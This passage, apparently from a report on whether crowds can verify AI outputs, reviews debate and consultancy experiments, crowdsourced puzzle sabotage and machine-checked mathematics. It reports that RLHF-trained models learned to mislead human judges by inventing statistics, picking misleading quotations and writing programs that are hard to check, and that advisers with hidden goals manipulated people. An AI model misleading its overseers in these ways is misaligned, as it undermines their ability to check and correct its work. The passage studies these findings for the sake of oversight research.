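| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People with the assistant did better than either people or the model alone, but the experiment was small, with only four people answering each set of 100 questions. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for doing so well alone that they hardly counted as a non-expert. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which people checking a hard output can't do. The group's vote gave more weight to confident answers, and it was wrong on 19% of the 84 exam questions where it reached the highest possible confidence.

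### Debate and consultancy

A judge who chats with one assistant hears only one side of the case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding an opponent helps. The 19 participants, mostly from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story that the judge had not seen, then argued over a question about it, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. Both could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

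The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 played the experts, debate no longer helped, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 repeated its quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges often caught it.

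A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and use the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. In separate tests, AI judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

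Both experiments gave the judge less information than the debaters, but the judge could understand everything in the story. Genuine quotations were also essential. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Debates about advanced mathematics would be harder to judge, because a lay person may not understand a genuine quotation from a proof.

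Later experiments used questions closer to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, but people judging the debates were right only 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that non-experts improved their judgments after AI debates. The researchers measured accuracy before each debate to confirm that the judges knew less than the debaters, but they call this an imperfect substitute for a real gap in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, including debate. In every game, the overseer's success rate fell as the system under oversight grew stronger.

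### Models trained to convince

The debaters and consultants were dishonest because the researchers told them to be. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* shows that ordinary training can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues trained two models to answer questions about stories, rewarding one for arguments that people had found convincing and the other for the kind of answers that chatbot users prefer. They rewarded a third model for programs that passed two very simple tests, because people checking programs mostly relied on such tests.

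People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often than before, although the outputs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs. The last two columns give the false acceptance rate for a majority vote of 101 judges, assuming the judges are independent and every wrong output is equally convincing.

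| Output and reward | One judge, before training | One judge, after training | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, rewarded for convincing arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 3% | 99.9% |
| Answers, rewarded for what users prefer | 46.7% | 70.2% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | Under 0.1% | 34% |

Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the model, made more errors after the model's training, so the increase did not come from a few gullible judges. Carelessness does not explain it either, since the judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

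The trained models invented statistics, picked out misleading quotations and made fewer of the contradictions that had revealed wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so judges had to rely on tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test the judge wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' errors misled people far less often. The judges who checked programs were students with programming experience, not complete laypeople, and people with less training would probably have had even more trouble.

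### Confirmation bias

A person who works with an AI model can also get better results without learning to detect its errors. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, like Bowman's participants when they worked alone. If that person instead accepts the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57% of the time, they will score about 76%. This is almost exactly what people with the assistant scored on the exam questions. The benefit disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

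Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the original transcripts and found signs of this strategy. The conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), reports that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they didn't consult the model. This evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. The story questions showed no such pattern, perhaps because participants had no prior knowledge of the stories to rely on.

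Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), which most people know little about. In the first experiment, each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

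Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 69% afterwards. Another group, who first read the model's arguments for both answers, were right 73% of the time. Accepting the model's original answers would have been right 75% of the time. Reading arguments for both answers did help people when the model was wrong, which suggests that the arguments made them less likely to defer to it.

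The second experiment gave people much more time, about 20 minutes per question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, at $17.50 per question. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then did their own research online. The researchers told them that GPT-4's answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

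People with the list were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 itself 75%. About 1,700 hours of research therefore produced no improvement over accepting every GPT-4 answer. On average, research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. One participant wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested questions about wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

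This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually comes with many true statements, and confirming them can make the conclusion seem more likely. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple forms of help, so their results do not count against methods such as longer debate.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

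One response is to ask people only about cases where they are likely to do better than AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models and paid online workers to judge whether each was accurate. An AI checker also judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of those judgements that agreed.

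The AI checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for an individual worker and 80.6% for a majority vote of about five workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' vote was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to the workers and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

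The researchers also gave the workers AI help. Showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict improved their judgements when the AI was right but worsened them when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations from web pages helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this evidence, the workers' vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 difficult sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

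About 167 errors remained, and the published figures imply that roughly 125 of them were in sentences on which the AI had been confident. Adding more people to the crowd would not fix these, because nobody reviews a sentence when the AI is confident about it, even if a persuasive error has misled the AI. Random audits of the confident cases would catch only a few of these errors.

### Warning people about manipulation

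Another response is to give people a second AI that watches for manipulation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. For some participants, a "warden" model read the conversation and sent private warnings but could not block anything.

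Manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. The warden's warnings also made people more suspicious of honest advisers, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation.

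A change of this size could matter even more to a crowd. A majority of 101 people would almost always choose what the adviser wanted if each independently had a 65.4% chance of being misled, and almost never if that chance were 30.4%. But when a warden fails to detect a trick, it fails for everyone who relies on it, so their errors would not be independent. The participants also made decisions from information they could understand, which is easier than finding a flaw in a technical argument.

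### Which errors a vote would remove

An average error rate does not show whether a vote would help. If a dishonest consultant deceives judges 40% of the time, a large vote could correct nearly all of these errors or none of them, depending on whether the consultant fools different judges on different questions or all the judges on the same questions.

For the two experiments that allow a direct comparison, the table shows how accurate individuals and votes were, and how accurate the votes would have been if equally skilled people had made independent errors. The first two estimates in the last column are minimums, because they assume everyone who was wrong chose the same option.

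| Task | One person | Vote | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with an AI assistant, four people | 75.4% | 78.0% | At least 85% |
| Story questions with an AI assistant, four people | 76.8% | 86.0% | At least 86% |
| Fact-checking all sentences, about five people | 75.1% | 80.6% | About 90% |
| Fact-checking difficult sentences with web evidence, about five people | 75.1% | 84.5% | About 90% |

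Voting reduced errors every time, but by only about a fifth in fact-checking without AI help. It helped more on the story questions and when workers saw web evidence. In both cases, people could look at original text instead of relying on the AI, which may have made their mistakes less alike. With only 100 story questions, though, the difference could partly be due to chance.

The results from Wen and colleagues suggest that shared errors were a serious problem for programs. Different people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If their verdicts had been related only through the truth, the correlation between two people would have been 0.49², or 0.24. Averaging the verdicts of n people would give a correlation with the truth of

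0.49 × √(n / (1 + 0.63(n − 1)))

This is 0.58 for five people and can never exceed 0.62. The judges probably missed the same faults because they wrote similar tests. A crowd would do better to pool its tests than its votes, because a program that fails even one valid test is wrong.

Michael and colleagues examined the debates that judges got wrong and often found more than one cause. In 38% of these debates the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round. Other judges would often avoid these mistakes, so a vote among several judges should correct many of them. But in 46% of these debates the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. More judges would not help there, because everyone who reads the same transcript lacks that evidence.

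A crowd could help more in consultancy, because each member can question the expert separately. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. If each conversation had a one in five chance of revealing the evidence, ten independent conversations would have an 89% chance of revealing it at least once. The members who found it would probably be outvoted, so the group also has to share what its members find. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who overcame a wrong answer had often caught the model contradicting itself, and they could have shown others the contradiction.

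Voting can't help if individuals do no better than chance. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), experts predicted which version of a web page would do better in a trial with real users. They were right 48.5% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 experts was right on 24 of 50 questions. The experts often agreed with one another and with AI models, but their agreement didn't help predict which version had won.

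Voting also can't easily correct confirmation bias, because everyone who checks an AI's answer starts from the same suggestion. A crowd could have some members work on the question before they see that answer. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, ten people who did the research without any AI were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who saw GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's suggestions can't have caused their mistakes, so their votes may be more useful than those of equally accurate people who saw its answers. This only works for questions that lay people can research themselves, which rules out most advanced proofs.

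Better judges may help more than additional ones. Two of those ten people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. When the workers in *Human-AI Complementarity* came back with more practice, their average individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, higher than that of the original votes by about five people. Some of that gain may have come from weaker workers dropping out. By then the web evidence no longer helped, and showing workers the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

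## Distributed puzzle-solving: the DARPA Shredder Challenge

The Shredder Challenge was a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held to find new ways of reading destroyed documents. In November 2011, thousands of strangers worked on the same set of jigsaw puzzles from the contest, on a website that recorded every move. Experiments on groups rarely have more than a few dozen people work on one task.

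DARPA cut five handwritten documents into more than 10,000 pieces and posted pictures of the pieces online (DARPA, 2013). Almost 9,000 contestants registered for a prize of up to $50,000. They earned points by answering questions about the documents and, according to Communications of the ACM, had to show how their reconstruction led to each answer. For one question, they had to identify the location a document indicated. The reassembled page showed a drawing of Cuba and a set of coordinates, so anyone who saw it could confirm the answer.

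Reassembling a document is a production task, but anyone who places two pieces side by side is also claiming that they belong together. On a shared website, everyone else can accept that claim or undo it, so the log records how a large crowd of lay people dealt with one another's mistakes.

### A board that anyone could change

Manuel Cebrian, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, led a team that entered the contest two weeks late. The team put all the pieces of a puzzle on one virtual board and let anyone on the internet move them. It promised to divide any prize among the people who made correct links between pieces and the people who recruited them. About 3,500 people took part, and the log contains 290,479 moves by 2,106 of them.

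The crowd solved the first three puzzles in four days, which put the team among the contest's leaders. The first two puzzles took about 12 hours each, although the second required three times as many links. Six times as many people worked on the second, for three times as many person-hours in total. The third puzzle was less encouraging, since it required 2.5 times as many links as the first but took ten times as many person-hours and five times as long to finish. Its pieces had few distinguishing features, which may explain some of the difference. The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of pieces, from about 20,000 pairs for the 200 pieces of the smallest puzzle to 18 million for the 6,000 pieces of the largest.

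At most a tenth of the users made half of the progress on each puzzle, and on the third and fourth puzzles the share was closer to a twentieth. The third puzzle attracted about twice as many users as the second, but the number who made at least one correct link did not increase. Most users left after a single puzzle.

Opening the board to everyone therefore partly served to find a few people who were good at the task. The puzzle made them easy to identify, because a correct link produces readable writing. A crowd that checks AI outputs may also contain a few unusually good checkers, like the two people who scored about 90% in the study by Recchia and colleagues. But organisers could identify these checkers only by testing them on outputs whose correctness was already known.

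### How quickly the crowd repaired mistakes

Users often broke correct links, by accident or while trying other arrangements. On the third puzzle, the largest the crowd solved, users restored 79% of these links within two minutes, 86% within ten minutes, and 94% within an hour. In Nautilus' *How Crowdsourcing Turned On Me*, Cebrian's collaborator Iyad Rahwan cites the ten-minute figure as evidence that the crowd recovered efficiently from its errors.

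This measure counts only correct links that users undid and later remade, so it misses plausible wrong answers that nobody questioned. Suppose one piece ends in "mor" and two others begin with "ning" and "tal". If the right word is "morning" but a user makes "mortal", everyone may move on because "mortal" is also a word. The mistake doesn't count as an error because nobody has undone a correct link. The researchers treated making and undoing wrong links as exploration, a normal part of solving a puzzle.

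Some of the fastest repairs may not have corrected a mistake. A user who moves a group of matching pieces one at a time breaks their links and remakes them a few seconds later. The researchers also chose a puzzle that the crowd had solved, and identified the correct links from the finished board. They could not have done this for a puzzle that the crowd had put together wrongly without noticing.

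How long wrong links survived would be a more useful figure for judging whether crowds can verify work. Restoring a broken link is comparatively easy, because the correct arrangement was on the board a moment earlier and its absence leaves a visible gap. Someone checking a flawed proof has no earlier, correct version to compare it with.

### Sabotage and the cost of repair

On the night of 20 November, after DARPA's public ranking showed how well the team was doing, one user began to take the fourth puzzle apart. By then, 342 users had made 39,299 moves over 38 hours. The attacker undid their work in 55 minutes with 416 moves, first scattering the pieces and then piling them on top of each other. Eighteen other users made 473 moves during the attack but could not save the puzzle.

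The crowd did better against a smaller attack, in which one user broke 88 correct links in just over two minutes. The organisers did not notice it, but the crowd did, and 16 users restored 86 of the links over roughly the next three minutes. The attack took 190 moves and the repair took 628, and the researchers estimated that the repair also took about eight times as much working time. This ratio comes from a single small attack. After the most destructive attacks, the organisers restored the board from a backup, so nobody could measure how much work a full repair would have taken.

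UC San Diego reported in December 2011 that the team easily restored the board because it had logged every move. The volunteers' confidence was harder to restore. Of the people who had worked on the fourth puzzle before the attacks, 98% made at least one more move, but nobody new joined them. The crowd now took about ten times as long to recover from setbacks. In the remaining two weeks it completed only about a tenth of the puzzle, and the team finished sixth. The university counted the fourth puzzle as completed in its announcement, but Nautilus shows it only partly assembled.

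The attacks may not explain the whole decline. The team took the website offline for a total of 20 hours, then introduced defences that also hindered honest users. A reputation system restricted what newcomers could do, and for the fifth puzzle the team admitted only some of its 20 best performers. The fourth puzzle was also about twice as large as the third, and the volunteers may have lost interest as their chance of winning shrank. These causes can't be separated using the log, because there was no similar crowd without sabotage to compare with. But the team introduced the defences in response to the sabotage, and they helped the saboteur by slowing the crowd down.

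The saboteur later claimed in an email to have recruited a crowd of attackers from the internet forum 4chan. Rahwan accepts this claim in his article, but according to the log, the known attacks came from eight accounts, probably run by just two people. This resembles a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many participants to sway a group's result.

Even with a complete log, the researchers found it hard to tell attackers from honest users, because people rushing to repair the damage made the same rapid, erratic moves as the attackers. Most visitors made a few moves and left, so someone who did only a little damage would have looked like an ordinary visitor. The log can't rule out sabotage of this kind. In a crowd that votes on AI outputs, a few dishonest votes would be at least as hard to spot.

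### False sightings in the balloon contest

Cebrian had dealt with dishonest participants in an earlier DARPA contest, the Network Challenge of December 2009. DARPA moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. Cebrian belonged to a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recruited more than 5,000 people in a few days and won in just under nine hours. The team promised $2,000 to the first person to report each balloon, $1,000 to whoever had recruited that person, $500 to the recruiter's recruiter, and so on. The payments for each balloon cannot total more than $4,000, however long the chain.

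Most of the reported balloon sightings were false. According to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang, Cebrian and colleagues, 2011), the MIT team received more than 200 reports, of which 30 to 40 were accurate. Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (2012), count 124 false reports out of 186. They think filtering the reports was the hardest task and probably the decisive one. In Popular Science's *MIT Harnesses Online Crowds to Beat Darpa Balloon Challenge* (2009), team member Riley Crane called false information "definitely the biggest challenge".

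The MIT organisers filtered the reports themselves, mostly with common sense. A real balloon usually attracted several reports that described its location slightly differently, such as by an address, a crossroads or a nearby landmark. False sightings also came in groups, but the reports in a group tended to give exactly the same location. Counting reports would therefore have been misleading. Small differences between reports were better evidence, because they suggested that several people had seen the balloon for themselves.

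The organisers also compared each reported location with the place the report was sent from, and rejected a Florida sighting sent from the Los Angeles area. They checked photographs for a DARPA official and a DARPA banner, which the agency had not mentioned in advance and most forgers left out. Other teams checked reports by phoning the sender or sending an observer. DARPA also told the teams which of their submitted locations were correct.

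Some of these methods would work for a crowd that checks AI outputs. Organisers could ask people to explain in their own words why a step is wrong, and treat identical explanations with suspicion. However, AI can now write the same false report in many different ways, so varied wording is weaker evidence than it was in 2009. Organisers also cannot verify most proofs or strategic plans by sending an observer, and there is no agency to confirm the right answer.

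### Paying people to check when errors are rare

Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues also proposed having the crowd filter its own reports. In their model, people check the reports of anyone they recruited, and pay a penalty if they pass on a false one. Let c be the cost of checking a report, f the probability that it is false, and P the penalty. Someone who passes on a report without checking it expects to lose fP, so checking is worthwhile only if

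P ≥ c / f

About two-thirds of the balloon reports were false, so a penalty of 1.5 times the cost of a check would have been enough. The required penalty rises as errors become rarer, because most checks then find nothing wrong.

This is a serious problem for checking AI outputs, most of which may be correct. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the penalty must be 50 times the cost of a check. For a check that takes 20 minutes, that is nearly 17 hours' pay. The penalty would have to be higher still if some errors were never discovered, which may happen with very hard outputs. Organisers could lower the penalty by planting errors. If planted errors raised the share of wrong outputs to one in five, a penalty of five times the cost of a check would be enough, at least while checkers couldn't tell planted errors from real ones.

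The model assumes that anyone who makes the effort to check a report reaches the right verdict. This is reasonable for a balloon sighting but not for an advanced proof. The model also treats false reports as honest mistakes or noise, and leaves malicious participants to later work.

### Why contests invite sabotage

*Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reviews ten public challenges and lists misinformation or sabotage as an unexpected lesson of four of them. Competition is one explanation, because a team that is behind can win by harming the leader. *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014) analyses this incentive with game theory.

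In their model, two teams compete for one prize. Each team can work in private or open its work to a crowd. Opening its work makes a team more productive but lets the other team attack it. Progress runs from 0 to 1. An attack costs the attacker a fraction q of the prize and reduces the other team's progress by d. Each team can see the other's progress before deciding whether to attack.

Suppose both teams use a crowd, and the team in second place is close enough to win by attacking unless the leader attacks too. The second team then wants to attack only if the leader does not, while the leader wants to attack only if the second team does. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so each team has to act unpredictably.

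The leader can guarantee victory by attacking, which leaves it with 1 − q after the cost of the attack. If it does not attack, it wins only when the second team doesn't attack either, so it expects 1 − t, where t is the probability that the second team attacks. The leader is indifferent when these payoffs are equal, so t = q. The same reasoning for the second team shows that the leader attacks with probability 1 − q. The two probabilities add up to 1, so there is one attack on average, however much attacks cost.

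Making attacks more expensive can even help the second team beat the leader. The second team wins if it attacks and the leader doesn't, which happens with probability q × q, where q is the cost of an attack as a fraction of the prize. The second team therefore wins 4% of the time if an attack costs 20% of the prize, but 64% of the time if it costs 80%, because the leader can then rarely justify the cost of attacking.

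Limiting the damage is more effective, because an attack is useful only if the gap between the teams is smaller than the damage, d. If each team's progress is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of a gap that small is 2d − d². The probability is 75% when an attack can remove half of the maximum progress, and 19% when it can remove a tenth. When d is below one half, both teams do best by using a crowd, whatever an attack costs.

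The surprising result about costs depends on the model. When attacks may fail, Naroditskiy and colleagues find that nobody attacks if the cost, as a share of the prize, is higher than the probability of success. In *Iterated crowdsourcing dilemma game*, Oishi, Cebrian and colleagues (2014) study a version in which teams must decide whether to attack before they know how much progress either has made, and find that a high cost does deter attacks. They also find that repeated meetings between the same teams help only when the cost of an attack and the damage it does are both small.

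Real saboteurs may also want something other than the prize. The person who emailed the San Diego team was competing too, but complained that crowdsourcing was "basically cheating" in a contest that should have been about software. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) provides better evidence for the competitive motive. It analyzed 38 million ratings on a design website and found that skilled contestants marked down their closest rivals. An AI company that needs a crowd's approval to release a product would have a similar reason to influence the verdict, and so would its competitors.

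### Applying the lessons to AI outputs

The shredded documents were hard to reassemble because there were so many pieces. Judging whether two pieces fitted together took patience and the ability to read, but no specialist training. The crowd's early success, like the room-assignment experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, therefore supports the conclusion that lay groups are better suited to work with many simple parts than to arguments they can't follow.

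Even for work with many simple parts, a large open crowd may not be the best choice. A small team from San Francisco won the Shredder Challenge after nearly 600 hours of work. DARPA reports that the team wrote software to suggest which pieces might fit together, and that people then verified the suggestions. This process resembles checking AI outputs more closely than the San Diego project does. Don Engel, whose two-person team came second, told Communications of the ACM that no human could consider every pair in the largest puzzle, so a computer had to find the plausible ones. But software also made mistakes that people could recognise at once, such as treating areas where a shredder had torn away the surface of the paper as blank. The winners also found independent evidence of how the pieces fitted together, in a repeating pattern of faint yellow dots left by a printer or photocopier, but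 few AI outputs come with evidence of this kind.

A crowd of checkers can avoid one weakness of the San Diego project if its members don't all control the same board. Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues point out that a false balloon report did not invalidate the other reports, whereas one person could destroy everybody's progress on a puzzle. Checkers' separate verdicts are more like balloon reports. In the earlier example, three checkers examined each step of a 200-step argument, and one flag was enough to mark a step as suspect. If 5% of the checkers are saboteurs who approve everything, and the organisers assign steps at random, the chance that the false step escapes rises from 2.7% to 3.8%. If the saboteurs instead flag everything, the crowd wrongly marks about 53 correct steps as suspect, up from 28, which wastes time but doesn't destroy anyone's work.

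This protection depends on who controls the accounts and how the organisers assign the work. If one person controls half the accounts and approves everything, the false step gets through 27% of the time. If people can choose which steps to check, three accounts are enough to get it approved. Public rating systems face similar manipulation of votes.

A similar imbalance between damage and repair could arise in checking proofs, because someone can write a false objection in a minute and an honest checker may need an hour to refute it. Organisers can reduce this work by requiring each objection to identify a specific step and explain what is wrong with it. Where possible, they can also have a computer check contributions before anyone spends time on them, as some open mathematics projects do.

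The San Diego attacks were easy to see because pieces flew apart on the screen, and the crowd noticed even an attack that the organisers missed. But an AI model that has learned to satisfy its judges produces errors that look like good work, so a crowd may have no sign that anything needs repair.

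## Open collaborative mathematics, from Polymath to machine-checked projects

Errors in a mathematical proof can be just as hard for a crowd to notice. Since 2009, some mathematicians have nevertheless invited the public to help prove theorems online. At first, participants found mistakes by reading each other's arguments. Later projects used a proof assistant for much of this checking, so organizers could accept work from strangers without having to trust them.

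### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed on his blog that anyone with something to say about a problem should be able to help solve it. His proposal became the Polymath projects, which Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. Gowers asked for short comments that each contained one idea, even an unfinished one. Participants numbered their comments, and when a thread became too long to follow, Gowers summarised it and started another.

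The first project was about the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns long strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Replacing every x in a pattern such as 1x3x by 1, then 2, then 3 gives a "line" of three strings: 1131, 1232 and 1333. According to the theorem, any collection that contains a fixed share of all the strings, however small, must include a complete line if the strings are long enough. Two mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

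After 37 days, Gowers announced that the group had probably found one. Gowers and the physicist Michael Nielsen counted about 800 substantive comments by 27 people up to that point. A high-school teacher was among the first to comment, but professional mathematicians, especially Gowers and Terence Tao, did most of the work.

Another project built on Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Participants reduced this bound to 4,680. James Maynard then lowered it to 600 with a new method and joined the project, which brought the bound down to 246 in 2014.

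Part of this work was easy to check. Number theorists showed that any suitable pattern of k numbers, moved along the number line, lands on at least two primes infinitely often. A pattern is suitable if, for every prime p, dividing its numbers by p leaves at least one possible remainder unused. The pattern 0, 2, 4 fails because dividing by 3 gives the remainders 0, 2 and 1, so one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3 wherever the pattern is moved. The bound on the gap between those primes is the width of the narrowest suitable pattern, which is 246 when k is 50. A computer could quickly test a proposed pattern, whoever had found it, but only specialists could check the argument about primes. On its public list of records, the project put question marks beside unconfirmed bounds and crossed out those that relied on withdrawn computations.

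Hartnett counts 15 more Polymath projects in the decade after the first. Several stalled, including one on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which concerns patterns in sequences of +1 and −1. Tao solved that problem in 2015 with the help of an idea from the project.

### Deolalikar's claimed proof

In August 2010, an online crowd examined a finished manuscript instead of writing a proof together. Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, had sent colleagues a claimed proof, about 100 pages long, that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. The manuscript soon spread, and readers discussed it on computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog and collected objections on the Polymath wiki.

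Within about a week, they had found serious flaws. Neil Immerman, an expert in the branch of logic that Deolalikar used, explained that a central part of the argument seemed to cover only a restricted class of computations, not everything a computer can do in a reasonable time. Other theorists compared the manuscript's hard problem with a similar one that computers can solve quickly. The second problem also had the features that supposedly made the first one hard, so the argument appeared to imply, falsely, that the second was hard too. This objection showed that the argument contained an error but didn't identify the faulty step.

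The best-known objections came from specialists in complexity theory and logic, and from leading mathematicians such as Tao. Other readers helped to organise the discussion, but no lay reader is generally credited with finding a fatal flaw. Some commenters used pseudonyms, so a few useful ones may have been amateurs. Public examination helped mainly by getting the manuscript quickly to the few people who could judge it, much as the open board in the Shredder Challenge attracted a few very good puzzle-solvers. Most AI proofs get much less attention than a claimed solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

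### From human moderators to a proof assistant

In the Polymath projects, each new participant could bring mistakes as well as ideas. Hartnett reports that a moderator had to check all the work carefully, which limited the size of a project. Dividing a proof into more pieces did not help much, because the same few people still had to check each piece and confirm that the pieces fit together.

A proof assistant can do most of this checking. In November 2023, Tao invited volunteers to translate into Lean a new proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets of numbers with unusually few different sums. The organisers wrote a "blueprint", a plan in ordinary mathematical language, and Tao divided the proof into statements that took about five lines each to prove. Volunteers claimed statements from a list, and the work took about three weeks. Tao wrote at the time that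 contributors could prove one statement without fully understanding the whole proof. This is close to the promise of factored cognition, but the people who divided the proof were experts who already had a complete version of it.

### The Equational Theories Project

Tao's next project began on 25 September 2024 and addressed questions whose answers nobody knew. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 contributors answered 22,028,942 of them.

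The questions concern an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members of a set into a member of the same set. Addition is one example. A law is an equation that must hold whichever members its letters stand for, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use ◇ at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 questions.

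Some answers are easy to follow. If x = x ◇ y holds for every x and y, then x ◇ anything is x, so x = x ◇ (y ◇ x) holds too. A counterexample shows that one law does not imply another. Suppose a set contains only 1 and 2, and a ◇ b is always a. This operation obeys the associative law, because (a ◇ b) ◇ c and a ◇ (b ◇ c) both equal a, but not the commutative law, because 1 ◇ 2 is 1 and 2 ◇ 1 is 2.

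One counterexample can settle many questions. If an operation obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, then none of those 100 implies any of those 4,594, which settles 459,400 questions. A computer search through operations on sets of up to four members found 524 counterexamples that together settled about 13.6 million questions.

Many more answers followed logically from others. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Swapping the two sides of every ◇ in a pair of laws also doesn't change whether the first implies the second. The contributors therefore needed to formalise only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, less than 3% of the total, and programs derived the rest. About 37% of all the possible implications were true.

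These shortcuts also made mistakes more dangerous. Every law implies x = x, which is always true. The law x = y, which holds only if the set has a single member, implies every other law. If the project had wrongly accepted that x = x implies x = y, its programs would have concluded that every law implies every other. Moderators would have needed almost 900 hours to read the 10,657 implications alone at five minutes each, without letting one such mistake through.

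Even a very accurate predictor would not have been good enough. After most of the work was complete, contributors trained a small neural network on 60% of the known answers. It predicted the others with 99.7% accuracy, which would mean about 66,000 errors across the whole set of questions. At that time only 362 of the hardest questions were still open, far fewer than the number of errors.

### The path of one contribution

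The volunteers used GitHub, a website where programmers share code and review each other's changes. Tao initially kept a list of tasks by hand, but according to *Thoughts and impressions thread* (Tao, 2024), this had become extremely time-consuming by the third day. The organisers then automated most of the process. A typical contribution went through the following steps:

1. Someone suggests a task on the project's chat forum or on GitHub, for example showing that the associative law does not imply the commutative law. An organiser posts it as an open task.
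2. A volunteer comments to claim it. The software allows only one person to claim a task at a time, so two people don't do the same work. Volunteers who get stuck can give the task up.
3. The volunteer writes the proof in Lean and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared code.
4. Lean and additional checking programs run automatically, and a maintainer, one of the people in charge of the shared code, reviews the change.
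5. If there are no problems, a maintainer merges it. The task closes and the public count of answered questions is updated automatically.

According to the Equational Theories Project's documentation, the project counted an answer as proven only after Lean had checked it, and treated every other claim, whether from a person or a program, as a conjecture. This let people share unfinished ideas without mixing them up with established results. It also gave volunteers little reason to create fake accounts, because a false proof would fail the check no matter how many people supported it.

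One participant, Shreyas Srinivas, complained on the second day that the system favoured fast workers, because others found most tasks already taken. A saboteur could also have claimed tasks and left them unfinished, but this would have delayed the work without making any answer wrong.

### The hardest cases

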